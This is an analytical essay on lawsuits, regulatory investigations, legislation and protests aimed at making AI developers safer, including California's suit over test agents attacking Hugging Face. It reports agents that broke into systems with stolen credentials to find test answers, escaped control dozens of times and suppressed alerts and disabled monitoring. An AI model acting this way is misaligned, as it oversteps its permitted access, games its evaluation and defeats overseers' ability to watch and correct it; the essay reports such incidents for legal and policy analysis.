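The FTC's investigation was closer to the advocates' concerns. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the agency had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic and reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month, Axios reported that the FTC was also demanding testimony from Anthropic's executives and from people at other AI companies. The investigation had begun in the summer under the FTC's power over unfair and deceptive practices. The Center for AI and Digital Policy had asked the agency to use the same power three years earlier, but there is no public evidence that its complaint influenced the investigation.

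### California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of experimental models when about 700 AI agents attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days. Boone reported that the agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability. Hugging Face concluded that the agents had been looking for answers to the test, and found that they had accessed five customer datasets.

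Bonta announced an investigation in September and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of the month. The subpoena was part of a formal inquiry into the incident, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), and his office was also monitoring whether the wider industry obeyed state law. On 16 November he sued the nonprofit and the company in San Francisco Superior Court.

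#### Claims and remedies

In his first claim, under the Unfair Competition Law, Bonta alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous without adequate safeguards and misled the public by promising secure test environments and close monitoring. Lecher (2026) writes in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* that Bonta told reporters companies must design and develop such tools safely, and argued in the lawsuit that the attack "was entirely foreseeable".

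His second claim is public nuisance, which covers interference with rights shared by a whole community. The California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) argues that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments. This claim could cover risks to people who have never used an OpenAI product. But it is less familiar to courts than false advertising, and the state will have to show that the danger extends well beyond Hugging Face.

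The state wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the danger. It also wants OpenAI to return improperly obtained money, give up profits from the alleged violations and pay $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, Xinhua reported.

The size of the penalty depends on what the court counts as a violation. OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, although it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. If the court counted 80 violations and held both defendants liable for all of them, the penalty would be $400,000. It could be far larger if the court counted a separate violation for each customer who saw a misleading statement. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more to safety than the penalty.

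#### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit appeared to single out the company for a problem every major AI lab had identified. He told Boone that since the incident OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and shared information with Bonta's office. Holtzclaw (2026) reports in *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* that in August the company had already announced more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and more computing power to monitor models' reasoning.

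Pusateri was right that other companies, including Anthropic and Meta, had similar problems, but this does not answer the allegation that OpenAI misled the public about its own precautions. Bonta also disputes the claim that OpenAI cooperated. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says that OpenAI answered his subpoenas mainly with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. A judge can settle that dispute by comparing what the state requested with what OpenAI handed over.

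#### Whether advocates contributed

The complaint's title page cites the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute, but not SB 53. In the opening pages, Bonta accuses OpenAI of failing to follow its own internal policies. The Midas Project had made much the same accusation, but those pages do not mention the group. SB 53 could still become relevant, because a breach of another statute can count as an unlawful practice under the Unfair Competition Law.

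Bonta had practical reasons to prefer the older law. It lets a court order a company to change its conduct, while SB 53 mainly provides for fines. The older law also let him base his case on an attack that had harmed another company, so he did not have to argue over what OpenAI had meant by an ambiguous sentence.

The advocates' concerns appear most clearly in a quotation from current and former OpenAI employees, who warned of a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Bonta uses it to explain why the case is urgent. His lawyers took warnings from AI workers seriously enough to quote one in the introduction, but this does not show that those workers prompted the investigation or supplied evidence about the attack.

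Much of the evidence in the complaint came from OpenAI. Bonta relied on the company's admission about the 80 incidents and on reports it published in October and November. According to Boone, OpenAI disclosed in one of these reports that agents working inside the company were able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

The dates also suggest that the attack prompted the lawsuit. OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July, and Bonta sued less than four months later. The February allegation had led to no public action in the five months before the attack. The second allegation could not have started Bonta's investigation, which he had already announced. He said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), a newsletter summary of a Politico report.

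The February allegation did, however, identify a weakness that later proved important. It concerned safeguards against misbehaviour by models inside OpenAI, which acknowledged at the time that its monitoring could not prevent harm. In July its monitoring failed to stop the attack on Hugging Face. The agents in that attack ran on different, experimental models, and nobody can say whether an inquiry in February would have prevented it. But Bonta could cite the allegation to argue that the danger was foreseeable, and OpenAI's own safety report would be stronger evidence.

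### What agencies' silence conceals

An attorney general has good reasons not to discuss an investigation, since publicity could help a company prepare its defence or damage the reputation of one that had done nothing wrong. But silence also prevents advocates from learning what happened to their complaints. The public record doesn't show whether Bonta's staff dismissed the February allegation within a day, are still studying it, or used it when they decided what to demand from OpenAI in September.

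A complaint might also change a company's behaviour even if no agency acts. OpenAI published its new framework three months after the Midas Project's first allegation. It may have wanted to avoid another dispute, but European rules are at least as likely an explanation, because the framework's four risks are the ones that the European Union's code of practice for AI developers singles out.

SB 53 will produce some public information, but probably not enough to show whether complaints lead to enforcement. From January 2027, California's emergency services office must publish an annual report on critical safety incidents, and the attorney general must publish one on reports from AI companies' employees. Both will contain only anonymous, combined information, according to ZwillGen's *Artificial Intelligence*. Neither has to list complaints from outside groups or explain what officials did with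 them.

Advocates can make their influence easier to trace by filing a formal, dated complaint with evidence the agency could not easily find elsewhere. If that evidence later appears in a subpoena or a lawsuit, the complaint probably contributed. The Midas Project based its allegations mainly on OpenAI's published documents. The allegations were therefore easy for anyone to check, but Bonta's lawyers could have found the same passages on their own.

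## Whether advocates can sue in their own name

Advocates who sue do not have to wait for an official to act on their complaint, but they need standing, which usually means a particular injury. Such an injury is hard to show when the feared harm is that advanced AI will one day hurt everyone. In November 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits asked a California court to stop five companies from developing new AI models. The defendants will probably challenge the nonprofits' standing first.

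### Why federal courts turn these cases away

In May 2025 Tamlyn Hunt, a lawyer and AI safety advocate in Hawaii, sued OpenAI in federal court. He wanted to keep ChatGPT and the company's other products out of the state until OpenAI could show that it had adequate safety measures. In Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, he wrote that the company itself had called for these measures.

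The court dismissed the case in September 2025. Its order, the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii's *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025), applies the test that every plaintiff in a federal court must meet:

- the plaintiff has suffered a real and personal injury, or is about to;
- the injury is fairly traceable to the defendant's conduct;
- a court order would probably remedy it.

Hunt wrote that AI "could" disrupt jobs and tourism and "may" misrepresent Hawaiian culture. The court found these harms too speculative, since a threatened injury must be "certainly impending". The harms would also have affected him no differently from anyone else in Hawaii. He argued that his expertise and years of advocacy set him apart, but federal courts have long held that expertise in a problem does not give someone a personal stake in it.

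He also failed the third part of the test. If the court had banned OpenAI from Hawaii, people there could still have used similar systems from other companies.

Advocates who sue in their own name must show an injury, and warnings about AI are not enough. In *Cousart v. OpenAI*, a 2024 case about AI's risks to humanity, a federal judge in California accepted that the technology might raise grave concerns but told the plaintiffs that they were "in a court of law, not a town hall meeting". The judge did not find that AI was safe, and noted that OpenAI did not seem to dispute that AI carried some risks.

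Hunt had permission to try again. According to Mealey's *Judge Wants OpenAI's Response To Motion For Restraining Order* (2025), the judge ordered OpenAI in October to respond to an amended complaint and a new request for an injunction.

The main obstacle is that a lawsuit can prevent a harm only if it is filed before the harm happens, when no one has yet been injured. The number of people at risk is less of a problem. If an AI system helped someone release a virus that made a million people ill, each of them would have a personal injury. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reported that lawyers were sceptical about preventive suits.

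New legislation could solve only part of this problem. Vandevelde, Samplin and colleagues (2026), in *The Article III Standing Problem for AI Scraping Anti Circumvention Claims*, explain that since *TransUnion v. Ramirez*, a 2021 Supreme Court decision, a plaintiff in federal court has needed a concrete injury as well as a breach of a statute. Even if Congress passed a strict AI safety law and let anyone sue under it, federal judges would still dismiss a case brought by someone the breach had not harmed.

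Even users of a product can fail this test. Inside Class Actions describes a case about Google's Gemini in which the plaintiffs listed sensitive information that the AI "could have" accessed but did not identify any that it had. The court added that they could remove the risk by turning the feature off. People who fear losing control of AI can't remove that risk themselves, but they would still have to show that the harm was imminent.

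### State courts and their different tests

State courts do not have to follow the federal test. Hunt pointed out that Hawaii's state courts were more generous to experts and long-standing campaigners, but he had filed in federal court. California's state courts apply different tests to different claims.

| Type of claim | What a private plaintiff must show | Who is most likely to succeed |
|---|---|---|
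| Any claim in federal court | A personal injury, actual or imminent, that the defendant caused and an order would remedy | Someone whom a product has already harmed |
| Unfair Competition Law | A loss of money or property because of the practice | A customer, or an organisation that had to spend money in response |
| Public nuisance | An injury different in kind from the rest of the public's | A company whose computers AI agents broke into |
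| Enforcement of a charity's purpose | A recognised role in the charity, an interest in its assets, or the attorney general's permission | A director, or perhaps a donor who gave on agreed terms |

A member of the public who only fears a catastrophe fails all four tests. State officials do not face this problem. The Florida Attorney General, for example, sued OpenAI under a power to enforce the law "in the public interest".

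#### Money spent in response

California's Unfair Competition Law once allowed almost anyone to sue on behalf of the public. In 2004, the state's voters approved a ballot measure that limited private suits to plaintiffs who had lost money or property.

The California Supreme Court made it easier for organisations to sue in their own name in 2023. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna*, a doctors' association had diverted staff time to deal with an insurer's policy on referrals. The court held that an organisation can have standing if it spends resources responding to a practice that threatens its existing mission. The organisation cannot count resources spent on the lawsuit or on preparing for it.

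A year later, the US Supreme Court took a stricter view in *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine*, holding that an organisation cannot create federal standing by spending money on research and advocacy against something it opposes. An advocacy group that diverts staff to work on AI may therefore have standing in a California state court even though it would have none in federal court.

#### Why Musk got further

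Unlike a member of the public, Musk could argue that OpenAI had taken his own money on agreed terms and then broken those terms. The judge let him take that complaint to trial, but not the claims he had brought on the nonprofit's behalf. As Russell reported, Musk lost because he had sued too late.

Public Citizen had given OpenAI no money and had no role in the charity, so in 2024 it could only write to California Attorney General Rob Bonta. One of its letters repeated Musk's allegation that OpenAI had stopped publishing details of how it trained its models, according to Public Citizen's *New Musk Lawsuit Provides Evidence that OpenAI Has Abandoned its Nonprofit Mission*.

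### The nonprofits' lawsuit of November 2026

On 12 November 2026 Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco Superior Court. They sued both OpenAI's nonprofit and its company. Charity law had given advocates a way to challenge only OpenAI, but the Unfair Competition Law applies to all five.

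Their lawyers include Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey, and Tyler Whitmer, who had written to the attorneys general about OpenAI's restructuring.

#### The injury

The groups say they had to divert resources from other planned work to address the dangers of the companies' models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). This closely resembles the injury the California Supreme Court accepted in *Aetna*, and it explains why they sued in state court under this law. It also means they do not have to prove that a catastrophe is about to happen to have standing.

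The companies can still object that an advocacy group exists to respond to problems like this one. If one of the groups had planned to spend a year on children's online safety and instead moved two employees to work on AI hacking, it could point to the work it gave up. For the Alliance for Secure AI, whose whole purpose is AI safety, working on AI hacking looks more like its ordinary work. But the *Aetna* decision also requires the practice to threaten the organisation's mission, and the Alliance can show that more easily. Probably only one of the four plaintiffs needs standing for the case to continue.

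The groups will also have to link their spending to each company they sue. If the Heat Initiative moved staff because of OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, it would need another reason to sue Meta.

#### The practices

The complaint lists five practices as unlawful, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026):

- developing AI systems that improve themselves;
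- developing AGI or superintelligence;
- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks;
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers;
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control.

Because the groups call these practices unlawful, they need to name another law that each practice breaks. Hacking is the easiest of the five to match to a law, because unauthorised access to computers is already illegal, though the statutes were written for people who break in on purpose. No law forbids a company from developing AGI.

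The groups therefore also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance. California defines nuisance broadly, including things that endanger health or interfere with the use of property. A private plaintiff who sues directly for public nuisance needs a special injury, but the complaint's title mentions only the Unfair Competition Law. The groups probably hope to use nuisance as the law the companies have broken, and to rely on their lost resources for standing. California courts have often let private plaintiffs use the Unfair Competition Law to enforce rules they could not have enforced directly.

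The groups have better evidence than Hunt did, because AI agents have since caused actual harm. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) begins with the attack on Hugging Face. It then describes agents that tried to hack a university's digital library, got into an Australian government health database, sent a false report to the Philadelphia police and bypassed a paywall to reach vote counts in Georgia. These incidents show that companies sometimes lose control of their agents. They are much weaker evidence that AI will kill people on a large scale, and the case for a complete halt depends on that claim.

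#### The executives' warnings

To close this gap, the groups quote the companies' leaders. Musk compared developing AI to "summoning the demon". Mark Zuckerberg wrote about making sure humanity keeps control of superintelligence. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25%.

The warnings are useful in court because a company cannot easily dismiss its own chief executive as an alarmist. They also help to show that the companies knew about the danger. But most of the warnings concern AI in general, while a judge has to decide whether particular companies are breaking the law. The complaint also quotes Altman's remark that AI will "most likely lead to the end of the world", which Hunt had used too. Altman said it in June 2015, months before OpenAI was founded.

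A passage in Anthropic's filing to sell shares may be more useful. Two days before the lawsuit, the company told investors that a catastrophic AI incident could cause more harm than the whole insurance industry could underwrite. Anthropic was describing its own business, and it can be liable if the filing misleads investors. But companies list remote dangers in such filings to protect themselves, so the passage does not show that Anthropic thinks a catastrophe is likely.

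#### The order and the likely defences

The groups want the court to bar the companies from developing or deploying any more AI models, according to Australasian Lawyer's *Advocacy groups sue five AI companies* (2026). They could not seek damages, because private plaintiffs cannot recover damages under the Unfair Competition Law.

OpenAI's reply to Hunt suggests how the companies will respond. According to MLex's *OpenAI seeks to dismiss Hawaii lawsuit over safety commitments* (2025), OpenAI argued that nuisance law does not cover "potential and abstract harm" from a lawful product, and that Hunt's complaints were policy questions a court could not resolve without weighing the interests of the whole society. The incidents of 2026 weaken the first argument, but the second is now stronger because the nonprofits are asking for far more than Hunt did. California judges may decline to use the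 Unfair Competition Law to make complicated economic policy, and a halt to AI development would affect the economy more than almost any other decision.

The companies could also argue that a halt would only let other developers take the lead. The nonprofits have partly answered this by suing five developers at once, whereas Hunt sued one. But an order from a San Francisco court would not bind the Chinese companies that make the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

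A judge who took the evidence seriously would be more likely to order something narrower, such as secure test environments or outside supervision of tests. Florida had already asked for an order of that kind in September, one that would bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. Bot Mutiny reported that the request was still pending in November, and that OpenAI said it had paused training of its most capable models after Florida's filing.

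Meta declined to comment on the nonprofits' lawsuit, and the other companies did not immediately respond to reporters. No court is known to have ruled on it by early December. Bonta filed the state's lawsuit under the same law four days after the nonprofits filed theirs. The state's case may give the judge a reason to be cautious, because it covers some of the same conduct and raises no doubt about standing.

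### Lawsuits by people whom AI has harmed

A parent whose child has died can sue over that loss directly, without having to argue that an organization diverted staff to deal with the harm. In autumn 2024 the nonprofit law group Tech Justice Law filed what it calls the first wrongful death case against an AI chatbot company, on behalf of Megan Garcia, against Character.AI, its founders and Google. Tech Justice Law's *Ensuring AI Safety* explains that the group applies established doctrines such as product liability and consumer protection to AI. The group also lists an active case against OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco.

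Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Altman in the same court over the suicide of their teenage son, Adam. They allege that ChatGPT caused his death, and their claims include defective design, failure to warn and a breach of the Unfair Competition Law, according to MLex's *California litigation over chatbot safety*.

A court can also act quickly for an individual in danger. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI, alleging that her former boyfriend had used ChatGPT to harass her and would use it to plan threats. Her *Ex Parte Application for TRO* (2026) asked the court to make OpenAI keep him off its products and check that he had not opened new accounts. About a week after she sued, Judge Harold Kahn ordered the company to keep his account locked until a further hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). Unlike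 someone who fears a future superintelligence, she could name the person who threatened her and the account he would use.

But the order covered one man's account. Injury cases usually end in compensation. They concern how a chatbot talks to its users, not whether a developer can control a much more capable system, so a company could fix every fault alleged in these complaints and still test dangerous agents carelessly.

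The threat of damages is also a poor deterrent for the largest risks. It gives a company a financial reason to prevent harm, but only up to the amount the company and its insurers could pay, and a catastrophe could cost more than that.

#### What discovery and settlements could add

These cases may still help with wider safety problems through discovery, the stage at which each side can demand the other's documents and question witnesses. The Raines' lawyers could ask who approved the release of a model, what the safety staff had advised and whether competition had shortened the tests. A developer may use the same staff and procedures to decide whether a model is too dangerous in other ways. Evidence from one case can also be used in another, as Florida did when it used material from Musk's trial in its own complaint.

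Judges often let companies keep sensitive documents confidential, and a company that fears embarrassing evidence has a good reason to settle before trial. A settlement can require product changes or an outside monitor, but only if the plaintiff wants those terms enough to bargain for them. A grieving family may reasonably prefer money and privacy. Advocates who support such cases can ask for public safety terms, but the lawyers' duty is to their client.

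Mak (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its 'Big Tobacco' moment*, compares the chatbot cases with the litigation against cigarette makers. For decades, individual smokers won almost nothing. States then sued to recover their medical costs, and by 1998 their cases had forced the industry to release millions of pages of internal documents and accept limits on advertising. The comparison suggests that injury suits may do most for safety when states bring cases as well. But tobacco had been killing people for decades before the states won, so the litigation is a discouraging model for preventing a sudden catastrophe.

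### The lawsuit against a slowdown

People who object to efforts to slow AI can sue too. On 18 September 2026, four paying users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reported that the users hoped to represent subscribers across the country.

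Six days earlier, Amodei had published an essay calling for the industry to slow down together so safety work could catch up. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. The subscribers say this amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, and that slower progress would make their subscriptions worth less. They also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several laboratories described competitive pressure against slowing down alone.

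The subscribers are paying customers, which gives them a more conventional injury than Hunt's. But they sued less than a week after the essay, so they too will have to show that they have lost something or are about to. They will also need to prove an agreement. Several executives can praise the same idea in public without promising each other anything, though Altman did say that OpenAI need not wait for an antitrust exemption to begin.

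The subscribers object only to companies agreeing with each other to slow down, not to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, warned that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between powerful companies controlled its safety. Safety advocates care about such agreements because a company that stops alone may fall behind a rival. An order in the nonprofits' case would avoid the subscribers' objection, since companies that obey a court have not made a deal with each other.

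AI companies can also attack safety rules in court. SpaceXAI is challenging a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, arguing that it violates their freedom of speech. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear a broad ruling on appeal could threaten other transparency laws. Whitmer's group, LASST, has filed an amicus brief against the company.

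## Legal moves compared with protest and legislation

Even an advocate who welcomes every gain in the October 2025 agreements could think the movement should have put its effort elsewhere, because charity law reached the governance of only one company. If OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee holds back a dangerous model, Google or Meta can release a similar one a month later. A statute can bind every large developer, whatever its corporate form. Protesters need neither standing nor a helpful law, so they can demand things that no current law requires, including a halt to AI development. They may also change what voters want, which could influence the two attorneys general who bargained with OpenAI, since both are elected.

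These arguments are about what statutes and protests could achieve. The results of both so far are easier to judge when compared with those of the letters, starting with other campaigns that targeted OpenAI in the same period.

### Four campaigns against OpenAI

| Campaign | Dates | Aim | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters to the attorneys general | January 2024 to October 2025 | Keep the nonprofit in control, or make OpenAI pay full value for its assets | The restructuring went ahead on conditions |
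| Stop AI's blockades | October 2024 to February 2025 | Ban AI development | No known concession; one member went to jail |
| Assembly Bill 501 | 24 March to 3 April 2025 | Forbid the conversion | The sponsor removed the language after ten days |
| Charitable assets ballot measure | December 2025 to August 2026 | Put OpenAI under a new state board | The campaign gathered too few signatures |

#### The bill that became a bill about aircraft

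On 24 March 2025 Diane Papan, a Democratic member of the California Assembly, rewrote her bill AB 501 to stop nonprofits like OpenAI from becoming for-profit companies. The text did not name OpenAI. According to Bloomberg Law's *California Bill Would Block OpenAI From For-Profit Conversion* (2025), it applied to "startup venture capital nonprofits" with revenue of at least $100 million over any five years. The bill would have barred them from selling assets worth more than $100 million in total or becoming business corporations.

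*New Bill AB 501 to Prevent OpenAI's Non-profit Conversion*, an online appeal for signatures, presented the bill as a way to hold nonprofits to the commitments in their charters. The AI critic Gary Marcus wrote in *Bill that would have blocked OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit* that Stuart Russell, Lawrence Lessig and the AI researcher Yann LeCun had signed a petition for the bill.

On 3 April Papan replaced the whole text with rules about aircraft liens (creditors' claims on aircraft). She made no announcement, and Bloomberg Law's *California Bill to Block OpenAI’s For-Profit Move Gutted* (2025) reported the change four days later. According to LegiScan's *CA AB501*, the Assembly passed the bill, still numbered AB 501, by 75 votes to none in January 2026, as a bill on lawsuits and liens.

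It is not clear why Papan gave up. Marcus repeated a rumour that Altman had called her just before the change, but offered no evidence. Rob Wiblin suggested on 80,000 Hours that the bill may have had drafting problems.

Two weeks after the bill collapsed, Russell and Lessig signed the Not for Private Gain letter to the attorneys general. The letter had a similar aim to the bill and some of the same supporters, so the different results probably depended largely on who had to agree. A bill needs a sponsor, majorities in two chambers and a governor's signature, and opponents can stop it at any of these steps. Bonta and Jennings already had the power to act and were already investigating.

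AB 501 might also have taken effect too late, since ordinary California bills take effect the following January and OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025. The legislature would have needed a two-thirds vote for the bill to take effect immediately, though even a pending ban might have frightened investors. But AB 501 would have forbidden the conversion outright, which is more than the advocates eventually got.

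#### The ballot measure

California voters can pass laws themselves if enough of them sign a petition. Johnson (2026), a reporter for CalMatters, described rival AI measures proposed for that year's ballot. The Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity (CANI), one of the groups OpenAI had subpoenaed, sponsored a measure aimed at the company's restructuring. As first filed in December 2025, it would have created a state board that could reverse conversions going back to January 2024, according to Ballotpedia's *California Oversight of Nonprofit Scientific and Technological Research Organizations Initiative (2026)*.

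The campaign amended the text in January 2026. The official summary, the California Attorney General's *Regulates Certain Nonprofit Research Organizations and Associated For-Profit Entities* (2026), describes a board of seven appointed experts that would define OpenAI's continuing obligations as a former charity. Companies under the board's supervision would have needed its approval before materially expanding the abilities of their advanced AI. Neither the October 2025 agreements nor any California law gives a state official that power. The state expected the board to cost up to the low hundreds of millions of dollars a year, with fees and penalties on the regulated companies covering most of it.

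CANI needed 546,651 valid signatures. Campaigns in California usually pay people to collect them, at a cost of millions of dollars. On 14 August 2026 the state told county officials that the petition had failed because the campaign had submitted too few (Hackeling, 2026, *County Clerk/Registrar of Voters (CC/ROV) Memorandum #26212*). The result is weak evidence of what voters thought of the measure, since they never had a chance to vote on it.

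#### Blockades at OpenAI's doors

Stop AI, a San Francisco group, wants an immediate ban on AI development. Its members repeatedly blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices between October 2024 and February 2025, as OpenAI announced its plan and advocates began to organise against it. On 22 February they locked a chain across the front door and sat down outside.

Wynd Kaufmyn planned to argue necessity at her trial, according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*. This defence excuses a crime committed to prevent a greater harm. It generally requires an imminent danger and no reasonable legal alternative. A protester who fears a future AI catastrophe therefore has much the same problem as Tamlyn Hunt, whose federal lawsuit failed because the harms he described were too speculative. The protester also has to explain why letters, petitions and bills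 would not have been enough.

The jury convicted Kaufmyn in June 2026 of interfering with a business, trespassing, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse, according to Local News Matters' *Jury finds woman guilty in protest that blocked access to OpenAI headquarters* (2026). She began a 14-day sentence in August. Al Bawaba's *First person jailed for protesting AI is woman aged 69* (2026) called her the first person jailed for protesting against AI. San Francisco District Attorney Brooke Jenkins said the verdict rejected the idea that protesters could endanger public safety "as a means to an end".

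Stop AI's activists credited their blockades with drawing attention around the world and getting Altman subpoenaed to testify, according to KQED's *OpenAI Critic Arrested for SF Protest Ahead of Activist Group's Criminal Trial*. But the subpoena came from the defence in the activists' own criminal case, and it did not open an investigation of OpenAI or oblige the company to change anything.

The restructuring never became a major cause for protesters. When the jury rejected Musk's claims in May 2026, Ruwitch (2026) counted about half a dozen people with anti-AI posters outside the courthouse. Nobody organised a large protest against the restructuring, so there is no public evidence of what one could have done.

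### Hunger strikes and a broken promise

In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter, also of Stop AI, began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters. He wanted Dario Amodei, the chief executive, to meet him, acknowledge that AI could threaten human existence and call for an end to its development. After 30 days without a reply from Amodei, he ended the strike because his body was beginning to shut down, Gazetteer SF reported.

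Other activists began a hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office that month with a narrower demand. They wanted its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to say publicly that the company would stop developing its most advanced models if the other leading developers did too. He made no such commitment during the strike.

A year later Hassabis publicly agreed with Amodei's call for the industry to slow down together. The London strikers had wanted something close to this, but no public evidence connects his statement to them. By then OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and senior employees of several laboratories had warned about competitive pressure. Either is a more likely explanation than a protest that had ended many months earlier.

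In June 2025 several dozen supporters of PauseAI, which campaigns for an international pause in AI development, had made a more specific complaint at a mock trial outside the same London office. They accused Google of releasing its Gemini 2.5 Pro model without promptly publishing the safety information it had promised at an international summit in Seoul in 2024. Dozens of British parliamentarians later signed an open letter making a similar accusation.

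Google had published a safety report on the model before the protest. The promise was voluntary, so PauseAI could embarrass the company but had no official to report a breach to. The protest may have helped interest parliamentarians in the issue, a real result for a small group, but it didn't change Google's legal duties.

### What research on protest can support

There is good evidence that protests can change politics. In *Do Political Protests Matter?* (2013), the economist Andreas Madestam and colleagues studied rallies that the Tea Party, a conservative American movement, held across the United States on 15 April 2009. Rain, which was unrelated to local politics, kept people at home in some places. Where the weather was dry, more people came, Republicans did better in the 2010 elections, and members of Congress voted more conservatively.

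Because rain is close to random, the study can separate the effect of the rallies from the political views that produced them. But those rallies drew hundreds of thousands of people and worked partly through elections, with one of the two main parties ready to benefit, so the result is weak evidence about a protest by a few dozen people outside a company's office. The study is more relevant to a national campaign that asks Congress for a law.

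Blockades, unlike marches, may reduce public support for a movement. In a series of experiments for *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff described different protests to participants. Extreme tactics, such as blocking traffic or damaging property, made participants less willing to support the movement. This gives advocates a reason to doubt that all attention is helpful. However, the experiments measured opinions soon after people learned of a protest, so they cannot show whether a blockade eventually leads to a law.

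### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's main AI safety law grew out of a failed bill, State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 of 2024. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to test them for catastrophic risks and be able to shut them down. It would also have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. A new state Board of Frontier Models would have helped with oversight.

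The Center for AI Safety, Musk, Anthropic and the Los Angeles Times editorial board supported the bill, while Meta, OpenAI and the former House speaker Nancy Pelosi opposed it, according to Crowell & Moring's *Gov. Newsom Vetoes AI Bill but Leaves the Door Open* (2024). Both chambers passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

Newsom objected that the bill applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large system while ignoring whether anyone used it in a high-risk setting. Wiener called the veto a setback for everyone who believed in overseeing massive corporations, according to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024).

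But Newsom then asked a group of experts to recommend a policy, and Wiener used their work for SB 53. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) describes these events and records that the state senate passed the new bill 37 to 0. Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto.

Supporters of SB 53 gave up most of what had made SB 1047 controversial in order to get a law passed. SB 53 lets developers choose most of what their safety frameworks require and gives the state no power to stop a release. The California Legislature's *SB53 Artificial intelligence models* also requires the state to plan a public computing cluster for safe and equitable AI.

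The advocates asked both the legislature and the attorneys general for strong restrictions, then accepted weaker ones that the other side would agree to. Their appeals to the attorneys general led to a committee that can halt a model, but only at OpenAI. SB 53, which came out of the legislature, covers all the large developers, but a company can comply fairly easily by publishing an undemanding framework.

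Encode worked on both campaigns. Its part in SB 53 is easier to trace than its influence on the attorneys general, because the legislature publishes drafts, amendments, votes and lists of supporters. SB 1047's influence on SB 53 is also fairly clear, since Newsom convened his experts after vetoing the earlier bill. Still, California might have passed some AI law without these groups. MultiState was tracking 1,071 AI bills across the 50 states in 2025, according to its article *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025).

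### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. The original text would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, much as SB 1047 would have. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December, but only after legislators agreed to drop that ban and bring the text close to SB 53.

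New York's law requires developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, whereas SB 53 usually allows 15 days, and a new state office will oversee developers. The law does not take effect until January 2027, so nobody yet knows how New York will enforce it.

Both laws drew opposition from well beyond the states that passed them. In 2025 a proposal in a congressional budget bill would have stopped states from regulating AI for years, but MultiState reported that legislators removed the proposal before the Senate passed the bill. In November Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, announced that it would oppose Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act, in his campaign for Congress. In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

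A statute binds more companies than an agreement with OpenAI does, but it also gives them all a reason to fight it together. Congress could override the statute, which would free developers from its requirements without any of them having to break it.

### Protests and votes in 2026

Protests grew in 2026, though not steadily. In July, hundreds of people marched from OpenAI's headquarters to the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind (Hunter, 2026, *Photos*). In August, 13 students occupied OpenAI's Washington office for about two hours before police removed them (Wilkins, 2026, *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*).

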